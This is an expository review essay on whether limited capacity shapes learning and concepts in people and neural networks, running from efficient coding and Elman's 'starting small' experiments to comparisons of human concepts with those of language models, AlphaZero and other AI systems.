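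Other experiments found biases in the opposite direction. In 2015, Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained both kinds of bias with a model that combines efficient coding with Bayesian inference. According to *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects*, the direction of the bias depends on the source of the noise. When the stimulus itself is unclear, expectations have more influence and pull the answer towards common orientations.

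Noise inside the brain can push the perceived orientation of a line away from common orientations such as vertical. Suppose a line is tilted 10° from vertical. The brain encodes orientations close to vertical more finely, so the same amount of internal noise might correspond to 2° toward vertical but 4° away from it. The line could then be anywhere from 8° to 14°. Because an efficient code already reflects which orientations are common, these two limits are equally probable. Their average is 11°, so the line looks more tilted than it is.

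People can also reallocate accuracy quickly. In *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* (2025), after people looked at one orientation for a long time, they were better at detecting changes around it and slightly better at right angles to it, but worse at orientations in between. The researchers interpreted this as a reallocation of a limited resource. They found that the change broadly suited the orientations likely to come next in recordings of what people see as they move about outdoors. But a neural network trained to predict the next frame of a video changed its sensitivity in the same way, so the pattern alone doesn't show which limit produces it.

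### Similar sensitivities without the same limits

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, tested whether such patterns require noise or a shortage of neurons, using three neural networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. The networks had no internal noise when tested, and their internal layers had more units than the images had pixels, but they were still most sensitive near vertical and horizontal.

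Untrained networks did not show this pattern. When Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on photographs rotated by 45°, the networks became more sensitive to oblique lines but kept some of their sensitivity to vertical and horizontal lines. The researchers traced this remaining sensitivity to the way some networks combine signals on a rectangular grid. They then tested hue, which the grid should not affect. Networks were more sensitive to common hues, and when the researchers shifted all the hues in the training images by 90° around the colour wheel, the sensitivity shifted too.

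Benjamin and colleagues argue that this happens because networks learn common features first. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a network's errors. They analysed a simple network that learns to reproduce images. Its sensitivity to each independent component of the images grows at a rate proportional to that component's standard deviation. In the two-signal example, the standard deviations are 4 and 1, so the network would learn the larger signal four times as fast. If training stopped early, the network would be less sensitive to the smaller signal, much as if it had too few bits. With unlimited training, it would reproduce both perfectly.

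Common features could also be more useful for a task, so the researchers tested the effect of frequency separately. They trained a network to identify the orientation of stripes and made the labels for common orientations less reliable until every orientation provided the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to common orientations.

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics applies to simple linear networks and may not describe brains. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) adds that whether such codes last and generalise depends on the structure of the network. Brains do have noise and limited energy, and both explanations can be true. But finer discrimination of common orientations is not enough to show a limit on neurons, because limited learning can also produce it. Practice could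 help distinguish the two explanations. If people are less accurate at oblique angles because they have had less experience of them, enough practice should close the gap, whereas under a fixed limit on coding, improving at those angles would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

### From sensory codes to concepts

Barlow equated redundancy reduction with the "economy of thought" that Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson described in the nineteenth century, when they argued that concepts bring order and simplicity to experience. But Barlow's code for fibres A and B keeps every input distinguishable, while the concept "bird" treats many different animals as the same. Dropping the smaller of two signals is more like forming a concept, because it discards information to save capacity.

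Evidence is also harder to obtain for concepts. Laughlin could measure contrasts in woodland separately from a cell's responses, whereas Zaslavsky and colleagues had to use naming data to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour. Goals also matter more for concepts. The retina supplies information for many activities, so giving equal weight to all errors is a reasonable approximation. A concept may serve only a few purposes, and a rare distinction, such as that between edible and poisonous mushrooms, can be worth making if mistakes are dangerous.

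*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) extends the idea beyond the early stages of vision. Its model learns, layer by layer, the directions in which natural images vary most. Its features matched human behaviour much better than those of a model that applied the method only to its last layer. The features that varied most were also the most noticeable to people, judging by their reaction times. But these features vary by degree, so they don't provide the boundary that a concept also needs. A learner who knows that animals vary greatly in size has a reason to encode size, but still has to work out which sizes count as "small".

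## Whether limited capacity helps learners find general patterns

Resource-rational accounts usually treat limited capacity as an obstacle that people cope with as well as they can, but some researchers have proposed that it can also be an advantage. A learner who can't store every detail may have to look for the pattern behind the details, while one with a perfect memory could memorise the examples and miss the pattern.

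### Small memories and language learning

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport reviewed evidence that people master a language less fully the later in childhood they first encounter it, and that this decline levels off in adulthood. For example, deaf children who first saw American Sign Language between the ages of four and six eventually signed far better than those who started later.

People may get worse at learning languages as they mature because an ability specific to language fades. Newport gave more attention to another explanation, known as "less is more", in which people get worse because their other mental abilities, such as memory, grow. On this account, young children take in only small pieces of what they see or hear, and these pieces are what they need to learn.

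Suppose a sign combines a handshape, a location and a movement, and each stands for one part of the meaning. A learner who takes in everything could link any of seven combinations of one or more parts of the form to any of seven such combinations of meaning, giving 49 possible pairings. A learner who notices only one part of the form and one part of the meaning has a single pairing to consider. That pairing will often be wrong, but correct pairings recur across signs more often than wrong ones.

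Children differ from adults in many ways besides memory, so the effect of age can't show whether limited memory helps learners find general patterns. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested the idea on a neural network that learned an artificial language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network received one word at a time and predicted the next. To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to keep track of "boys" across the clause in between. Its only memory of earlier words was a copy of its internal activity after the previous word.

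The network failed when Elman trained it on the whole language from the start. It succeeded when training began with 10,000 simple sentences and the proportion of complex ones then rose in steps. It also succeeded on the whole language when its memory began small. Elman limited the memory by erasing the copy after every third or fourth word in the first phase. He increased the interval to six or seven words by the fourth phase and stopped erasing in the fifth.

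Elman argued that short stretches of text contain few long-distance links, so the network first learned to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and could then build on these distinctions. The network that was given everything at once found a partial solution and got stuck, because its training method makes only small changes and can't jump to a very different solution.

### Attempts to repeat the result

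In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained 240 networks on six versions of a similar language. Starting with simple sentences did not improve results in any version and made them worse overall.

The versions of the language differed in how much a clause revealed about the noun it described. In the most English-like version, a clause after "dog" could mention only things that dogs do in that language, such as barking. These hints help a network keep track of the noun until it reaches the main verb, and they increased the advantage of starting with the full language. Starting with simple sentences helped only in an extreme case, where every sentence in the full language was complex and the clauses were unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

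With settings close to Elman's, networks did badly whether they started with the full language (average squared error 0.088) or with simple sentences (0.107). With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error on the same language was 0.0042. Elman's first network therefore probably failed because of its training settings, not because it had too much memory. Rohde and Plaut argue that such networks learn short-range patterns first even without a memory limit.

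These experiments varied the input but not the network's memory. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) report that limited memory was also unnecessary, and that restricting either the input or memory became a hindrance as the language became more like English.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *When Less is Less and When Less is More* (Conway, Ellefson and Christiansen, 2003) describes a 1999 study in which adults learned some sign language, either with or without a second task to occupy their memory. Those without the second task were less able to use the signs in new contexts. But a later study that limited people's capacity while they learned an artificial grammar found no benefit, and another found that younger children did not outperform older ones.

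In their own experiments, Conway and colleagues presented sequences of letters that followed a grammar, either from simple to complex or in random order. People who started with simple sequences then judged 63% of new sequences correctly, compared with 53% for the random order. With a second grammar, the figures were 70% and 55%. When the researchers replaced the letters with spoken syllables, the order made no reliable difference. Each group had only seven to nine people. The results are also more relevant to teaching order than to limited memory, since someone with an excellent memory might benefit from the same order.

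### Small samples and strong correlations

Limited memory could also affect how people notice that two things go together. In *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations*, Kareev (2000) assumes that people judge from samples of about seven items, because working memory holds about that many. When the true correlation is above 0.5, a sample of this size is more likely to exaggerate it than to understate it. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a few samples fall far below the true value while most land slightly above it. Kareev argued that this makes strong correlations easier to detect.

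Suppose two events each happen half the time and match (both happen or neither does) on 80% of occasions, which is a correlation of 0.6. An observer decides that the events are related if they match on enough of the occasions in a sample. The table shows how often the observer detects this relation, and how often the observer raises a false alarm when the events are unrelated.

| Matches required | Sample of 5: detected | Sample of 5: false alarms | Sample of 10: detected | Sample of 10: false alarms |
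|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 3% | 11% | 0.1% |
| At least 80% | 74% | 19% | 68% | 5% |
| At least 70% | 74% | 19% | 88% | 17% |

If the observer requires 80% of occasions to match, the smaller sample detects more real relations, as Kareev argued, but it also produces more than three times as many false alarms. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson raised this problem in 2005, arguing that Kareev had considered only cases in which a correlation exists and that the advantage disappears when the analysis includes cases without one. Kareev replied in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* that the result does not depend on how the analysis treats the probability that a correlation is real.

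Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, simulated samples of five and ten from populations with a correlation of either 0.56 or zero. They scored performance as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Samples of five did better when the observer required a sample correlation of at least 0.8 or 0.9 to report a correlation, and samples of ten did better at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

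The table shows why a small sample is not an advantage in itself. An observer who sees ten occasions and requires 70% of them to match detects more real relations, with fewer false alarms, than the observer who sees five. More memory can therefore hurt only someone who keeps using a strict rule that no longer suits the sample. People might do this. Conway and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which people with smaller working memories were better at detecting correlations, although Rohde and Plaut dispute that interpretation.

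### Fewer hypotheses and less overfitting

A more general mathematical argument for limits is that learners overfit more easily when they have more hypotheses to choose from. Overfitting means learning accidents of the examples instead of the pattern behind them. A rule that is no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no examples right. If a learner can try 1,000 such rules, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%.

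A standard result in statistics sets a limit on the damage. Let H be the set of rules the learner can distinguish, |H| their number and n the number of examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The examples must be independent and come from the same source as the new cases. A learner with k bits for storing a rule can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules. If δ is 0.05 and there are 100 examples, the square root is 0.18 for a learner with 5 bits and 0.43 for one with 50. With 10,000 examples, it falls to 0.018 and 0.043. A tight storage limit therefore offers much better protection when data are scarce, but the advantage becomes slight when they are plentiful.

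The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so a learner may still do well when the value is high. If the limited set contains no good rule, the learner would do badly even when the value is low, because its error on the examples would be high and its error on new cases would be close to that.

### Learning with more capacity than necessary

Very large neural networks can memorise all their training examples and still do well on new ones. In *Excess Capacity Learning*, Dubova and Sloman (2023) use three polynomial curves fitted to the same 20 points to illustrate how this is possible. The points come from the curve y = x − 0.5x³, with random noise added.

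- A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so it misses the bends.
- One of degree 20 passes through every point but swings wildly between them.
- One of degree 1,000 also passes through every point, yet stays fairly close to the true curve.

Adding capacity thus makes predictions worse and then better again, a pattern called double descent. Many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through the 20 points, and the fitting method tends to pick one that behaves well between them. The way the learner searches, rather than a shortage of capacity, restricts the solution. Large networks are also biased toward simple rules, even before training, which has a similar effect.

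Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, point out that a polynomial of degree 3 also predicts well. This limit works because the true curve has degree 3, which a learner would seldom know in advance. They conclude that simple scientific models predict better when their assumptions are right and worse when those assumptions are wrong. For example, it is sensible to assume that an untested drug does nothing if most such drugs do nothing, but not to assume that aspirin has no side effects. Extra capacity doesn't guarantee good predictions either, because very large models sometimes overfit badly.

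Dubova and Sloman suggest that people may also learn with excess capacity. The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) gives the example of someone who has a bad burger and remembers every detail, including the day of the week. The day may indicate which chef was working, even though it seems irrelevant.

As evidence of excess capacity, Dubova and Sloman cite findings that people remember individual members of a category and also quickly recognise its average member, even if they have never seen it. People also invent needlessly complicated rules, and often can't ignore a cue after being told that it is irrelevant. These findings count against the idea that people store only a summary of a category, but they don't establish excess capacity. A learner with limited capacity could store a summary and some of the examples, and using an irrelevant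 cue may be a failure of attention.

In *Excess Capacity Learning*, which expands earlier work of the same title, Dubova and Sloman (2026) derive predictions for learners with too little capacity to store their experiences, just enough, and more than enough. In the commentary *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, Shtulman asks whether the extra details that learners store always become part of a single representation. For instance, people may keep an intuitive theory alongside a scientific one and reason inconsistently as a result. In *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024) propose that remembering events and learning rules compete only when capacity is limited.

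A learner can have excess capacity in this sense and a small working memory. Elman limited how much of a sentence the network could use at once, whereas the polynomials differ in how richly they can represent what they have learned. A person could hold only about four chunks in mind and still have a vast long-term memory.

### Forgetting in language models

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can use distant words in their input window as well as recent ones. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested whether transformers learn better when their memory of earlier words fades. They trained small models, with 13.7 million parameters, on 10 million words of text, much of it transcribed speech. Children hear about this much language in their first two to five years. Thamma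 and Heilbron repeated the test with 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12.

A transformer gives each earlier token (a word or part of a word) a weight. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied this weight by a retention value B(d), where d is the distance back to the token:

B(d) = 1 if d < E

B(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1)/(n − E)]^(1/(eα)) if E ≤ d < n

Here n is the length of the window, α controls the rate of forgetting and e is about 2.72. E is the length of a buffer in which memory is perfect. If n is 256, E is 10 and α is 2, a token 10 places back keeps 64% of its weight and one 50 places back keeps 28%.

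Without the buffer, forgetting made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. They also made many spelling mistakes, apparently because they forgot the beginnings of words. With a buffer of 5 to 10 tokens, or about three to seven words, forgetting improved their predictions. The table compares models with a 10-token buffer to models with perfect memory. Lower is better for prediction error, and higher is better for the other measures.

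| Effect of forgetting | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (cross-entropy) | −0.0135 | −0.0207 |
| Accuracy on a grammar test | +1.04 points | +2.30 points |
| Fit to self-paced reading times (log-likelihood) | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to eye-tracking data (log-likelihood) | −17 | −18 |

The improvement in prediction was small, about as large as the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. Thamma and Heilbron could detect it because they trained pairs of models that shared a starting point and an order of examples. Grammar improved most clearly for relations over a moderate distance, such as subject-verb agreement. Agreement between neighbouring words, as in "these dogs", did not improve, presumably because both words usually fit inside the buffer.

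Giving the models a more human-like memory helped them learn but made them worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

Thamma and Heilbron kept the rate of forgetting constant, whereas Elman gradually relaxed the memory limit. Thamma and Heilbron report that Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) tried Elman's approach with transformers and also found that it improved the models' grammar, but mostly late in training, when the limit was largely gone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the limit helps by restricting what the network learns first, unless early training prepares the network for gains that appear only later.

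### Simplification in older adults

Working memory declines with age, so if a smaller capacity generally helped people find patterns, older adults should sometimes have an advantage. Eppinger, Ruel and Bolenz (2023), in *Diminished State Space Theory of Human Aging*, review experiments in which older adults mostly do worse. They argue that older adults have difficulty representing the structure of a task, such as which menus on a ticket machine lead to which others.

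In one experiment, an action could lead to either of two states, and one was five times as likely as the other. Older adults represented the two as almost equally likely. They had kept track of which states were connected but lost most of the information about how often each connection occurred.

This simplification can lead to much worse choices. Suppose the left button gives 10 points five times out of six and otherwise nothing, while the right button has the opposite odds. The left button is worth 8.3 points on average and the right one 1.7. Someone who considers both outcomes equally likely values each button at 5 points and has no reason to prefer either. Someone who remembered only "left usually wins" would choose correctly.

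Some of the tasks in the review did not reward planning, so ignoring the probabilities in those tasks may not have put older adults at a disadvantage. But they also planned less in a task where planning earned more reward. Eppinger and colleagues mention one possible benefit of a rigid representation, though they do not present it as a finding. It could stop people from changing their idea of a category just because its members have become rarer.

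The decline in working memory may not be the main cause. In the younger group, but not the older one, people with better working memory planned more. The difference between the groups also remained after researchers controlled for working memory. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of limited memory, but they show that a simpler representation isn't necessarily more general.

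### When a limit helps

Limited capacity is most likely to help when data are scarce. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit of forgetting to shrink for models trained on billions or trillions of words, because these models can learn from the text itself that nearby words usually matter most. Their results don't yet show this, since forgetting helped more with 100 million words than with 10 million.

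The limit also has to remove the right things. Elman describes a network learning exclusive-or from two inputs. If it doesn't see the case with both inputs on until late in training, it usually learns "yes if either is on" and can't correct itself afterwards. Restricting the examples helps with a grammar if the short sentences contain the distinctions that the long ones need, but in exclusive-or the missing case is the only one that distinguishes the rule from "yes if either is on".

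Finally, a capacity limit has to match the learner's environment to help. Forgetting distant words suits everyday speech because most grammatical links are between nearby words. Thamma and Heilbron note that novels, academic papers and computer code, which have more long-distance links, might give different results.

A limit that meets these conditions acts as a correct assumption about the world, but a learner can have the assumption without the limit. A transformer could start with a bias toward recent words that it can override. If it learned as well from 10 million words as a transformer that forgets earlier words, the benefit would come from the assumption that words depend mostly on nearby words, not from having less memory.

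## How human concepts compare with those of AI systems

AI systems allow comparisons over a much wider range of capacities than experiments on people do. If people have a concept only because of their limits, a system without those limits should have little use for it.

### Three human limits

Griffiths starts from three limits that everyone shares. People have limited time, because they must learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. They often have to learn from much less, since anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain with fixed processing power. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of their brain into someone else's.

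Griffiths connects each limit with something people are good at. Limited time favours learners who can draw the right conclusion from a few examples. Limited computation favours breaking problems into parts and reusing old solutions. Limited communication favours language, teaching and institutions that preserve what earlier generations learned.

Machines can have much more of all three resources than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on more than 400 billion tokens of text. A person talking nonstop would take roughly 5,000 years to produce that much. Developers can also add computing power and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

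The Rubik's cube illustrates how the computation available to a solver affects which concepts are useful. Any starting position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but these shortest solutions have little structure, so Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences, which fit in a short booklet, and work towards subgoals such as finishing one side first. The 30 or so extra moves are worth making because people then don't have to memorise a solution for each of about 43 billion billion positions. A machine with the full table could look up every solution, so it would not need the concept of a finished side.

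Griffiths's other example is Go. Experts have described some moves by AI systems as alien because they could not tell what the moves were meant to achieve. Griffiths explains that such a system picks whichever move is most likely to give a small advantage many moves later, whether or not that move achieves a subgoal. The cube is the stronger example because no machine has a table of every Go position, so Go programs have to simplify too, and their moves may serve subgoals that experts can't identify.

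AI systems face some of these limits in another form. Their data and computing power are limited by a budget instead of a lifespan. Data can be scarce whatever the budget, as in cosmology, or when software has to learn a new user's preferences before the user gives up on it. A self-driving car has to respond in time. Language models can use only the text that fits in their input window, and they have to communicate with people through the words and pictures that people use with each other. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most where they face similar constraints.

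### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Even a system without human limits might develop human concepts if the world makes those concepts useful to everyone. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts.

1. To predict how something affects distant things, an observer needs only a small summary of it.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life.
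3. Many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

A gas in a sealed box is the standard example. Collisions between molecules quickly scramble nearly all the information about their individual movements, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Later work on the hypothesis defines a good summary, Λ, by two conditions on separate parts of a system, X₁ and X₂:

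I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≈ 0

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Suppose Λ is the temperature and the two parts are opposite ends of the box. Under the first condition, someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one end by studying the molecules at the other. Under the second, someone could work out the temperature from either end alone, so two observers who each saw only one end would arrive at the same temperature, however different their minds were. This example does not show whether concepts such as "chair" or "justice" meet these conditions.

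In the stronger, "unique" version of the hypothesis, there is one natural set of abstractions, and people and AI systems will both converge on it. In the weaker, "useful" version, there are many good abstractions, but few enough that an AI system with broad knowledge will probably have ours among its own. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked their progress by picturing how a reference island moved against the stars, while Western sailors pictured their ship moving across a map. Both methods work, which is evidence against the unique version but not the useful one.

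### Objections and replies

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. Changing any of four things can remove a shared abstraction.

- **Senses.** A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue".
- **Environment.** Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one.
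- **Constraints.** A program plays a game on a board of 36 black or white squares, and scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it can store a separate instruction for every square. If it has to be short, it will group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half".
- **Goals.** An equally short program that scores points for a white rim and a black centre will group the same squares into "rim" and "centre".

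A defender could restrict the hypothesis to minds alike in all four ways. Harwood points out that the hypothesis would then nearly reduce to the claim that identical minds have identical abstractions.

One reply in the discussion accepts only the condition about the environment. Different senses slow convergence but don't prevent it, since people developed concepts of infrared light and radio waves without being able to see either. Different goals and constraints shouldn't prevent it either, as long as they push a system to become capable at many kinds of tasks. The reply concedes that the hypothesis would be false if such systems failed to converge. Less capable systems would use only some of the natural abstractions, but they would choose from the same set of distinct options rather than from a continuous range.

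The board game is a weak counterexample because every game starts from a random arrangement. No square predicts any other, so the board has no structure to discover, and the categories can come only from the scoring rule. Another commenter adds that if both programs played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories, since they would help it predict the other's moves.

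But the condition about capability makes the hypothesis hard to test. When a system lacks a human concept, a defender can always say that it isn't capable enough yet. Researchers would have to measure capability separately, on tasks that don't depend on the concept.

Limited resources also matter in this reply. With exponentially more computing power, a system could predict the gas by simulating every particle, without the concept of temperature. Natural abstractions take far less computation. This agrees with resource-rational accounts about why minds simplify. The remaining disagreement is over how much a mind's particular limits affect which simplifications it uses.

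### Categories inside language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared human categories with those inside more than 40 language models of 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The human data came from three 1970s studies and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in a space with many dimensions. The researchers used k-means, a standard method, to group the items by position into as many clusters as there were human categories.

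On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement in each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. Size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. The exact level of agreement is uncertain, because the paper reports an average of about 0.45 for the models' input layers, but its detailed tables list only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less for most other models.

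The models matched human judgements of typicality much less well. If a model represents a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, its embedding for "robin" should be closer to its embedding for "bird" than its embedding for "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a system from 2013 that gives each word a single fixed embedding, did better, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.44.

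Finally, Shani and colleagues scored how efficiently each set of categories compresses the items:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

This is the rate-distortion trade-off again, with X as the item, C as its category and β set to 1, and a lower score is better. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, and the researchers concluded that models compress aggressively while people keep more nuance. One might instead expect systems with more capacity to keep more detail.

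However, the researchers measured distances in each model's own embedding space, which strongly favours the model. For a given number of clusters, k-means is designed to minimise the average squared distance, which is the second part of the score, but people never used those distances to form their categories.

Suppose a model places four animals on a line by where they move: robin at 0, bat at 2, penguin at 8 and seal at 10. Another observer places them by their bodies: robin at 0, penguin at 2, bat at 8 and seal at 10. Pairing the closest animals groups the robin with the bat on the first line and with the penguin on the second, but either grouping uses one bit.

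| Categories | Score with the model's distances | Score with the other observer's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Fliers and swimmers | **2** | 17 |
| Birds and mammals | 17 | **2** |

Each set of categories scores better than the other in the space it came from. A fairer test would also score both sets using distances based on people's similarity judgements of the items.

The loss of detail also came from k-means, not the model, which still has a separate embedding for each word. The result is therefore poor evidence that language models keep less detail than people.

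The typicality result doesn't have this problem, because it involves no clusters. But it concerns embeddings, and a model might still give human-like answers if asked which birds are typical. The researchers needed access to embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, which included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

### Rules for visual puzzles

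*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside".

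OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text and could run code, while people solved 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer. The researchers also checked whether the rules behind correct answers used the concepts that the puzzles were meant to test. About 27% of the rules from o3 and Gemini did not use those concepts, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

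In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote exactly that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule worked for the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Across all the puzzles, people's rules more often contained words such as "object", "shape" and "line", while models more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "index".

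People may have used unintended rules more often than 7% of the time. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, close to the figures for o3 and Gemini, but probably not all of them were.

A bigger problem is that people saw pictures while the models received grids of numbers standing for colours. Numbers have an order, which people looking at coloured squares would have no reason to consider. People given the numbers might have found the same shortcuts as the models, but Beger and colleagues did not test this. They also gave the models pictures, and in that condition o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%, so it could find many of the human concepts but had trouble applying them.

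The study is good evidence that a model can answer correctly without having a human-like concept. It is weaker evidence about what kinds of concept the models have, because the form of the input may explain much of the difference. It did not include models released after these three.

### Chess concepts learned without human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have copied human concepts from one. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity in its network. This is some of the best evidence that human and AI concepts converge, but it is limited to a setting where people and the program share the same board, rules and goal.

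The program also has concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for these and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction, v, in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and minimised

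‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the worse one. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, leaves most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple.

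The researchers kept only concepts that helped another AI program play better and that contained information missing from human games. They chose chess positions to illustrate each one. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

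After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, the grandmasters chose similar moves more often. The study had only four players and compared their answers with their own earlier ones, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But the players' comments showed that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero does not have these habits.

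If so, the grandmasters lacked these concepts because of their experience, not because the concepts were too complex for a human brain. That may not be true of all AlphaZero's concepts. The researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, so their results don't show how many others people could never learn.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar mixture in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. Another possible reason for the fall is that these layers keep mainly the information needed to choose a move. Once the network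 has used control of the centre to evaluate a position, it no longer has to store that concept separately.

### Whether models converge with each other and with people

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike as they improve because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers test it by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing how each network arranges them. Some measures compare the whole arrangement, while others compare only each input's nearest neighbours.

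According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is overwhelming evidence that models' representations converge with each other, and even with those in the human brain, but no agreement on what they are converging towards. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions about the brain from the convergence hypothesis. Models should match brain activity better if they are larger, if they are trained on a wider range of tasks, and if they handle images as well as text.

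However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores without making them more alike. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores that random reshuffling produces. After the correction, measures of the overall arrangement of items largely stopped showing the apparent convergence. Networks for different kinds of data, such as images and text, still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. For example, two networks might both place "wolf" nearest to "dog", but one might place it twice as far away as the other does. Comparisons between models and brains need a similar check before a better match in larger models can count as convergence.

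Training can also make networks less alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained connections, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity between trained models could therefore come from their shared design. The models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. However, the comparison used a similarity measure called CKA, which is affected by network size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists CKA among the measures whose upward trend with size largely disappears after the correction by Gröger and colleagues. The two figures are therefore more a reason to be cautious about raw scores than a measure of how much training drives models apart.

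Agreement about neighbours is the most secure of these findings, and it resembles the results of Shani and colleagues. Models could group robins with penguins, as people do, and still disagree with people about which is the more typical bird. But the networks may agree about neighbours because they have all learned from what people chose to record, rather than because of the structure of the world. People took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text used to train them.

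### Capacity, data, goals and bodies

AI systems differ from people in their capacity, what they learn from, their goals and their bodies. Most comparisons between the two involve several of these differences at once.

| System | Learned from human material | Goal in training or play | Form of input | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models tested on categories | Yes | Predict words | Text | Good on boundaries, weak on typicality |
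| Models tested on puzzles | Yes | Solve the puzzle | Mostly numbers | Mostly the intended concepts, but more shortcuts |
| AlphaZero | No | Win at chess | Board positions | Many human concepts, plus others |

The simplest way to study the effect of capacity is to compare models of different sizes. Shani and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect on agreement with human categories in English, but that larger models agreed more in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They attribute this to the smaller amount of text in those languages, because larger models are more likely to have seen enough of it. The difference would then be an effect of data rather than capacity. In colour naming, by contrast, Imel and Zaslavsky found that only the model best at using examples in its prompt covered the full human range.

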